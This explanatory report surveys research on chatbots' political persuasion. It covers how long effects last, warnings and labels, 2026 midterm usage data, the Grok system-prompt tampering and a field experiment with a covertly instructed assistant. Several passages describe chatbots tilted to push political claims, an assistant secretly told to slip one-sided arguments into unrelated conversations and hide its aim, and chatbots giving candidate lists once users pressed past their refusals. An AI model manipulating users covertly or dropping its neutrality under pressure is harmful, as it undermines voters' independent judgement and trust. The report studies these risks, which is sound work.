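### Familiar candidates and obscure policies

Voters also differ in how much they already know about the subject. An opinion can be modelled as the average of everything a person has heard about a candidate or policy, with each item scored from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). Suppose a voter has heard 100 things about a famous candidate, averaging 20, and a chatbot adds 10 that all score 100. The average rises to (100 × 20 + 10 × 100) ÷ 110, or about 27. If the voter had heard only 10 things beforehand, also averaging 20, the same conversation would raise the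 average to 60.

This is a simplification, since people forget some information and reject some, but it fits the results. Chatbots changed Americans' views of Trump and Harris only slightly, Canadians' views of their party leaders more, and Massachusetts voters' views on psychedelics the most.

Researchers often choose issues on which they expect people to be persuadable. Velez and colleagues picked universal basic income partly because it was not a prominent issue and appealed to people in both parties. The 60 issues in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had all produced relatively strong effects in earlier research, so its average shift of 12.6 points is larger than the same chatbot would achieve on a typical issue. Both teams needed an effect large enough to study, but a campaign cannot choose its issues so freely.

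Zaller's account predicts that people who know less about politics are easier to persuade once a message reaches them. The debating experiment provides some support for this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference is modest, and it is in the AI's lead rather than its total effect. Of the 14 political, demographic and psychological traits they examined, only knowledge and prior opinion made a significant difference to the lead.

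Party made little difference in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT changed the minds of both Democrats and Republicans. Trust in AI may matter more. Lin and colleagues found that participants in Canada who trusted AI changed their views more, and that the effect in Poland was smaller among older people. They found both patterns by searching through many traits after the experiment, so the patterns need confirmation. Researchers still dispute whether different groups respond differently to the same message, as Salvi and colleagues note.

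### How much of the effect remains

Several of these research teams contacted participants again weeks or months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study of about 50 people's moral judgments, did the same.

| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British policy issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
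| Chen and colleagues | Policies on undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 57% (0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale) |
| Lin and colleagues | American presidential candidates | More than a month | 34%, or 25% on cautious assumptions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy issues | Median of 10 months | 14% (12.9 to 1.9 points out of 100) |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | Two weeks | All of it |

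Roughly a third to a half of the effect on political views therefore remains after a month. The effects of human persuasion also fade. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the human video fell from 0.349 points to 0.196 over five weeks, and the chatbot's effect faded at almost the same rate.

The percentages measure different things. Chen and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups at both dates. Lin and colleagues measured how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up. On average, someone who had moved 10 points during the conversation was 3.4 points from their starting position more than a month later. This method can detect a lasting effect with fewer participants, but it relies on a correlation, and people who moved a lot may differ from the rest in other ways. The cautious figure of 25% assumes that the 16% of participants who did not return had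 gone back to their original views.

When Lin and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups directly, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained at the follow-up, but that remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, but the two groups were equally likely to say they would vote for Trump.

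The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that some people keep their new opinion for a long time and others soon return to their old one.

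It is not clear why people move back toward their original preferences. Lin and colleagues found little evidence that forgetting the conversation or hearing the other side's arguments explains it, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out either explanation. Participants who could remember something about the conversation did not keep significantly more of the change in candidate preference, and those who had followed election news closely did not lose significantly more.

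### When a campaign should talk to voters

Because the effects of persuasion fade, campaigns have reason to persuade voters late. Suppose a campaign can pay for 100,000 conversations, and each raises the chance of a vote for its candidate by 5 percentage points. That would add 5,000 votes if the effect lasted. If the conversations take place a month before election day and 40% of the effect lasts, the gain falls to 2,000 votes. Conversations on the final day would keep nearly all 5,000, if voters were still as easy to persuade.

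Conversations may be less persuasive close to an election. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, canvassing had almost no effect in the last two months of a general election. In the example, late conversations are the better choice only if their immediate effect is still more than 2 percentage points. None of the studies in the table repeated the same conversation at different dates before one election, so they cannot show whether chatbots also lose their effect as the vote approaches. The American experiment took place about two months before the vote, when candidates' arguments were already familiar but the final weeks of campaigning were still to come.

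The dilemma should be milder for a ballot measure, since many voters know little about it even in the last week. Early voting also helps a campaign, because someone who posts a ballot the day after a conversation has no time to return to their earlier view. A dishonest campaign also benefits from persuading voters late, because opponents and journalists have little time to correct a false claim.

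### What makes people resist

Politicians increasingly accuse chatbots of political bias, and such accusations can reduce a chatbot's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned participants to read one of three messages, or nothing, before talking to a chatbot. One message was a general note that AI systems can be biased. The other two were warnings that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The stronger warning also described the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

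The stronger warning reduced the change in beliefs by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. Warned participants kept paying attention, and they wrote and argued more. The warnings' effects did not differ significantly by party, strength of partisanship or how much people said they knew about the topic.

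The chatbot kept most of its influence despite the warnings. Resisting it was not necessarily good, because the chatbot was correcting beliefs that economists consider mistaken, and the warnings left more people holding those beliefs. A politician who convinces supporters that chatbots are biased may make them less receptive to accurate information as well as to propaganda.

#### Warnings about motive

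Teaching people how AI can mislead them cut attitude change by about half across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Orchinik and Rand told participants that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. They also told some participants which side the AI would argue for, but that made no significant difference.

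The figure of one half is uncertain. On a 100-point scale, the warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two calculations differ because they weight issues differently, and the shift without a warning varied greatly from one issue to another.

Disclosing a particular chatbot's purpose had a similar effect in Britain. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its aim. Their attitudes moved 6.3 points, half as much as without the disclosure. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure. The disclosure reduced persuasion about equally whatever participants' initial view of the policy.

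An operator who wants to mislead voters will not volunteer this information, and may lie if the law requires disclosure. But schools, journalists or election authorities can give a general warning without the operator's help. The warning may become less effective as people get used to it, which none of these experiments tested.

A longer lesson can also make people harder to persuade, though it is unclear why. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise, in which people act as a language model in training, lowered the odds that an AI would persuade them. Participants reported knowing more about AI afterwards, but those who reported knowing more were not noticeably harder to persuade.

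#### Labels

Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know when they are talking to one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent label based on the EU's design. Attitudes moved 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

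The label gave people little new information, since 98% to 99% of participants recognised that they had been talking to an AI even without one. But labels also fail to reduce persuasion when they provide new information. Participants in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) read messages about policies, and 94.6% of those who saw a label naming a human or an AI as the author believed it. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI.

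The warnings that worked gave people a reason to doubt the speaker's motives. Knowing only whether the speaker is an AI or a human doesn't give them that reason, since either can offer balanced advice or propaganda.

### Whether persuadability has a ceiling

Chatbots might keep improving without becoming much more persuasive, if there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. *Levers* cites theories of communication that predict such a limit. People have commitments that arguments rarely change, and they can read and absorb only so much at a time.

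Party loyalty may be one such commitment. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) confirmed that ordinary American campaign messages do not change which party people identify with. They then asked partisans to imagine extraordinary events, such as their own party causing an economic collapse. Only 12% imagined switching parties, compared with 5% of those who imagined that nothing had changed. If an economic collapse would move so few people, a chatbot's argument is unlikely to move many more.

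There is no clear sign that AI has reached a limit in how persuasive it can be on policy issues. The AI was more persuasive than even the best human in the debating experiment, so human skill does not set the limit. The most persuasive chatbots in the *Levers* experiments moved opponents by 26.5 points, but most opponents were still well short of complete agreement.

However, each further gain takes more computation than the last. In those experiments, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. A second gain of the same size would take a hundred times the original computation and a third a thousand times, though returns can diminish this way without ever reaching a ceiling.

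Testing several generations of models on the same issues with similar participants would give better evidence. If the models' arguments kept improving by other measures while their effects on opinion levelled off, that would suggest a limit on how far the audience can be persuaded. The evidence would be stronger if different methods, such as better prompts and reward models, levelled off at the same value and combining them added nothing. Participants would need to start far enough from complete agreement that the top of the scale could not cause the plateau.

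Researchers would also have to vary the length of the conversation. Nine minutes of reading may limit how far any argument can move someone, but several conversations over a month might move the same person further. Any limit on persuasion probably also depends on the subject. It could be only a few points for presidential candidates and several times higher for an obscure ballot measure.

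## How often AI-generated political arguments reach voters

In most experiments, researchers paid people to hear a chatbot's arguments. In ordinary life, voters may ask a chatbot about politics, a campaign may use AI to contact them, or they may come across AI-written content on websites and social media. There are detailed figures from the American midterm elections of November 2026 on how often people ask chatbots about politics. Researchers know less about how many voters receive AI campaign messages, and least about how many see AI-written content online.

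### Voters who ask a chatbot

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information, most of them to learn about candidates or issues. Pew surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October, and *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists fact-checking as another common purpose. In a country with roughly 270 million adults, 8% is more than 20 million people. The number probably grew in the two weeks before the vote.

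Chatbot companies' own records seem to show much less interest. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The sample was 250,000 conversations from one week in September, so these shares come to about 1,275 and 25 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) points out that 0.01% is the top of the confidence interval, so requests for a recommendation may be rarer still.

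Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in a newsletter about AI and democracy, gives an earlier figure based on data Anthropic released.

| Period in 2026 | Subject of the conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records | about 0.5% |
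| 21–27 September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| 21–27 September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 21–27 September | Whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Election Day, 3 November | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Election Day, 3 November | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

Some of the differences come from how the categories are defined. The 5.75% includes academic research on public policy and help with government services, whereas Free Systems used a much narrower category, which ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. But the share of conversations about elections or voting rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. Many of the extra conversations probably came too late to affect a vote, because some users had voted early and others were presumably looking for results.

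According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of Anthropic's products in 2024 and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. Comparing 2026 with 2024 is harder because the 2024 figures include other companies' software that runs on Claude, and the 2026 figures do not.

#### How half a percent can be 20 million people

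Pew's 8% is a share of adults and Anthropic's 0.51% is a share of conversations, so both can be right. If half of adults use chatbots, the 8% who asked about the elections are about one in six users. If each of them asked once, and every user had 50 conversations during the campaign, about one conversation in 300, or 0.33%, would be about the elections.

Even a small share of an assistant's conversations can be a large number. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a week with Americans, 510,000 (0.51%) would be about elections and 10,000 (0.01%) would include a request for a recommendation. Free Systems recalls that Facebook executives used to point out that political content was only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still thought a platform with billions of users could shape elections through that 6%.

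Most of these conversations probably contained no argument for a candidate. In April and May, nearly half of political conversations with Claude ended in an explanation, more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. Most persuasion experiments used chatbots instructed to take a side, so the usage figures are weak evidence of how often voters encounter anything similar. The figures also leave out political arguments that an assistant inserts into conversations about other topics, a tactic Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks.

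#### Why people who ask may respond differently

A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis suggested that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought may influence them more than one researchers gave them. The midterms offer some support for the first point. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests, and voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. Voters are also easiest to persuade when they know little about the choice, as the Massachusetts vote on psychedelics showed. Requests for advice are rare overall, but they seem to be concentrated in the contests where advice could matter most.

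People who ask chatbots about politics may follow it more closely than average, which would make them harder to persuade. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held theirs later. The primaries raised the share of conversations that were political by about a fifth, or 0.1 percentage points. The largest increase was in Oregon, which also had the highest turnout of the states voting that month. But these are state averages, so the people who asked may not be the ones who voted. Without an experiment on people who seek political information from chatbots, it is unclear whether the usual survey results overstate or understate how persuadable they are.

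Users also influence the answers they get. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who usually votes Republican but not for candidates allied with Donald Trump's movement, spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT and told NPR it was "just kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot might select material that pushes people further in the direction they already lean, and leave them more confident without having learned much. Persuasion of this kind would win a candidate few votes from the other side.

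A liberal Democrat in Los Angeles got more direct advice. The voter wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The voter had already settled on the goal, but a recommendation could decide the choice between two acceptable candidates.

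### Chatbots as voting advisers

The main American chatbot companies say they want their products to be politically neutral. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as objective by default and says it should not hide relevant viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. Late in the campaign, reporters tested how chatbots handled requests for voting advice.

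McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test in which reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent in New York and asked five chatbots about state races. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. Gemini refused throughout, and no chatbot gave the independent a list.

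The test shows that the refusals were easy to get around, but not that the chatbots were changing minds. The lists were based on preferences the supposed voters had just stated, so they were more likely to confirm a choice of party than to reverse it. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% supports that objection for Claude.

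#### Wrong answers

Chatbots can also affect an election by giving voters false information. McQue reported on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools that the Dewey Square Group conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from Claude's website and found them similar.

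The Washington Post asked chatbots for 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they named a district, it was wrong 22% of the time (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*). They therefore gave the right district about 41% of the time. Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, which is too harsh, because telling a voter that the district can't be found does less damage than naming the wrong one.

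An error about a deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinion. It would help a candidate only if it affected one side's supporters more than the other's. The Dewey Square Group's results on criticism of candidates are more relevant to persuasion. When the researchers asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate, the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources.

Shortly before these reports appeared, OpenAI had linked ChatGPT to voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works collects from state and local officials, and Anthropic had announced a similar feature for Claude. Chatbots can also find current information by searching the web, and Anthropic (2026) describes using more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether its models would do so. But searches can return inaccurate pages, and the Post traced many of the errors in its voter guides to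 AI-generated websites.

### Campaigns that contact voters with AI

Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters before the midterms. They gave a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Some campaigns also used them to try to change voters' minds.

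Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, was one candidate who adopted the chatbots, though he said he was "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News that they were another way to make people feel heard. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, which appeals to a campaign with few volunteers, but getting voters to reply is the difficult and expensive part.

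OpenAI bans political advertisements on its platform and large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so campaigns that want AI to persuade voters in conversation at scale need another developer's model. OpenAI still allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for tasks such as translation and internal briefings.

#### The penalty for using AI

Voters may hold the use of AI against a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered very important. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether the conversation was with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

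In both countries, people judged AI outreach to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. It also made them more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns and gave them a worse view of the organisation responsible. Openly persuasive outreach also got worse ratings than informational outreach on all five measures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people resist persuasion because they feel someone is trying to limit their choice, and object to AI because they expect a person to make political arguments and be accountable for them.

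These results suggest that AI outreach could damage a campaign's reputation, but they are weaker evidence that people would refuse to talk to the chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also measured willingness to take part in the conversation and did not find the same consistent AI penalty. In an earlier study, they had found that people were less willing to join a citizens' discussion if an AI would facilitate it. Neither result shows how people respond to a real text, because participants judged a description rather than receiving a message.

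The experiments on labels found that knowing the other side is an AI does little to reduce persuasion once a conversation has begun. A campaign could therefore win over some of the people who reply while annoying many of those who don't. It could avoid the annoyance by hiding its use of AI, as long as nobody finds out, which gives it a reason to break disclosure rules.

### AI-written content in circulation

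AI-written articles, posts and comments can reach people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot or answer a campaign's text message. Nobody has a reliable count of how many voters read them, partly because text is hard to trace. OpenAI now adds an invisible watermark to images its tools make, and anyone can check for it on a public website, but a paragraph copied into a social media post carries no such mark. Asking readers would help little, since almost everyone who read an AI-written message in Bai and colleagues' weapons experiment thought a person had written it.

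Some of this content may reach voters through chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny, campaigns and influence operations now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. This practice, called generative engine optimisation, resembles the older one of designing web pages to rank highly in search results. Someone who distrusts party websites might accept the same claim from a chatbot, particularly if they do not check the source. The Post's faulty voter guides drew on AI-generated websites, which shows that chatbots do pick up unreliable material, but not that anyone had planted it to win votes.

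Even an accurate count of views would be poor evidence of persuasion. Suppose an AI-written post gets a million views, but half come from automated accounts, people abroad or voters who have already seen it. That leaves 500,000 voters. If half of them scroll past and 80% of the rest already agree with the post, 50,000 readers are left to win over. Raising support among them by 1 percentage point would add 500 supporters. If a volunteer's post would have reached the same people and been equally persuasive, using AI would have added no supporters, though it might have saved the volunteer time.

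## Covert persuasion by an everyday assistant

The fear is that the company behind a popular AI assistant could quietly instruct it to favour one side in an election. A campaign that texts voters has to get them to reply, but millions of people already read the assistant's answers. In overt persuasion, the persuader is open about the aim. Here the persuasion would be covert, because the political arguments would appear in conversations about something else. Someone who would never discuss politics with a chatbot might still ask it for help with a household budget and find a sentence about tax policy in the reply.

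### Grok and South Africa

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) describes one user who asked where a photo of a grassy landscape came from and another who asked about a baseball player's salary. Both got replies about violence against white South Africans. A South African court had found the genocide claim untrue in February, but Musk had circulated it on X.

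xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

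A single edit made a widely used chatbot push a political claim, but users noticed almost at once. Three months earlier, Grok had briefly stopped showing results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI blamed that change on an employee too. The earlier incident was closer to what people fear, because users are much less likely to notice a missing search result than unprompted claims about South Africa in a conversation about baseball.

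xAI also changed Grok's politics on purpose. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, as Fortune (2025) reported, and to be willing to give "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives an example from this test. Under the prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, but under a July prompt it named the left. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A short instruction can therefore tilt a chatbot within days, though not very precisely.

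### Biased assistants in the laboratory

None of this shows whether Grok changed anyone's mind. For that, researchers have built biased assistants and randomly assigned people to use them.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants knew only that they would be using an AI. In one task they learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the subject was. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative version became more supportive than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less supportive. On subjects that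 liberals usually favour, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved people in a liberal direction.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and the chatbot commented on their plans. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one put more emphasis on security and the liberal one on fairness.

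Only 54% of participants who used a biased version of the assistant recognised the bias, and those who did changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest protective effect from recognising the bias. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards and chose unfamiliar topics, both of which tend to make effects larger.

An assistant can influence people who aren't asking it anything. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with biased autocomplete. If someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the software might suggest finishing the sentence with an argument for abolition. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw such suggestions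 ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Even people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions changed their views. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. The study did not test this explanation with a randomised comparison.

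The evidence is less clear on whether an assistant persuades people when nobody has told it to take a side. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with models that had no instruction to persuade. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. But Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no detectable effect when models discussed policy issues normally, and could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. When they told the same models to argue for one side, attitudes moved over 10 percentage points more than in the normal conversations.

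The two studies may differ because one asked about candidates and the other about policies. Aldahoul and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence about policies because it comes from a randomised comparison, whereas the 0.7% and 4.6% were measured before and after a conversation. Their result suggests that a deliberate instruction is more worrying than the political leanings a model happens to pick up in training.

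### A field experiment on covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned participants a political subject. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if people used an assistant for their own purposes and it raised politics only when an opportunity arose. They built an assistant with web search, voice conversations and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled.

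For the first four weeks, all participants used the assistant without any hidden instruction about universal basic income, the experiment's policy topic. The researchers paid them to do weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or researching economic data. People who already used another chatbot could give the new assistant a document describing their preferences. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

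On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- The control group of 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- The covert group of 1,422 got an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- The overt group of 632 kept the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

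Participants in every group earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The secret instruction told the assistant to watch for mentions of jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. The assistant could then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. A second AI model checked these additions, and the system removed closing paragraphs where they seemed forced.

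The final survey asked three questions about basic income before and after a short chat. The answers before the chat show the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion, while those after it show the effect of the overt conversation, because the control group chatted about autumn instead.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
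| Attitude, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no (95% interval) | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

One conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. Velez and colleagues count the 0.034 SD effect as statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The ordinary 95% confidence interval just touches zero. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect, and the estimates did not clearly grow over time.

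The 1 pp estimate is not distinguishable from zero, but its interval includes effects as large as 3.7 pp, which would be larger than the average advertisement's effect in a survey. The yes-or-no question alone therefore can't show that covert persuasion is harmless. The three-question index is more precise and provides better evidence that the effect was small.

### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

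Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of every user's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money and the economy. They did this in all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic.

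People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. A classifier judged that about 18 of those gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income, but the assistant mentioned it in only about two, or 3.4% of all conversations. Some of these mentions did little to support the assigned position. When the assistant was supposed to argue against basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

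To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the share reached, as in the email example at the start. Among people who took the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points:

effect among those reached = 0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

(The rounded figures give 0.067.) The interval runs from 0 to 0.136 SD, so even its upper end is well below the 0.36 SD of the overt conversation. If covert arguments had persuaded the people who heard them as much as the overt conversation did, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers found. Only about half the group heard a covert argument, which roughly halved the average effect. The rest of the tenfold gap arose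 because the covert arguments persuaded the people who heard them much less than the overt conversation did.

Brevity is one likely reason. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A passing remark in an answer about job applications also gives the user little reason to think about the policy or raise objections that the assistant could then answer.

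The gap is probably also partly due to the effect of covert remarks fading over time. The survey measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a covert remark might be weeks old. Among people who had a conversation with an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. Among people who had one in the previous seven days, it was 0.087 SD. But whether people were in these groups depended on how they used the assistant and when they took the survey, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

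More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would later provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence about heavy exposure, because even 1.87 conversations in eight weeks is very few.

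The overt conversations had shown that the models could persuade people about basic income. Secrecy wasn't the obstacle either, judging by a pilot that the same team ran in July. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a secret instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version ended up 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable by the final survey. The assistant concealed its aim in the pilot too, but every participant had a full conversation about social media.

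### What users noticed

The covert group became slightly more suspicious of the assistant. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for feeling biased. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. The drop in willingness to keep using it was 0.113 standard deviations, more than three times the persuasion effect.

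Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, because a company that manipulates its users may lose them to a competitor. The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The covert group did not send significantly fewer messages, and its trust in the assistant did not fall. Payment for weekly use may have kept people from leaving, so the experiment can't show how many would otherwise have switched. A company could also accept a slightly less popular product in exchange for influence, particularly if users had years of saved conversations they did not want to lose.

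Arguing more forcefully would probably strengthen the deterrent. People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated its chat about autumn. For the covert assistant, the difference was 0.13 SD.

### Whether a company could do better

Covert persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would normally be. Basic income is a low-profile issue that is relevant to many everyday questions. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also paid people to talk to the assistant and suggested economic topics to them. An assistant trying to help a presidential candidate would have fewer natural opportunities to persuade users, and their minds would be harder to change.

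Because of other features of the study, its results probably understate what a determined company could do. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had post-trained the models to persuade. Participants had known the assistant for only a few weeks before the hidden arguments began. They had also agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them warier.

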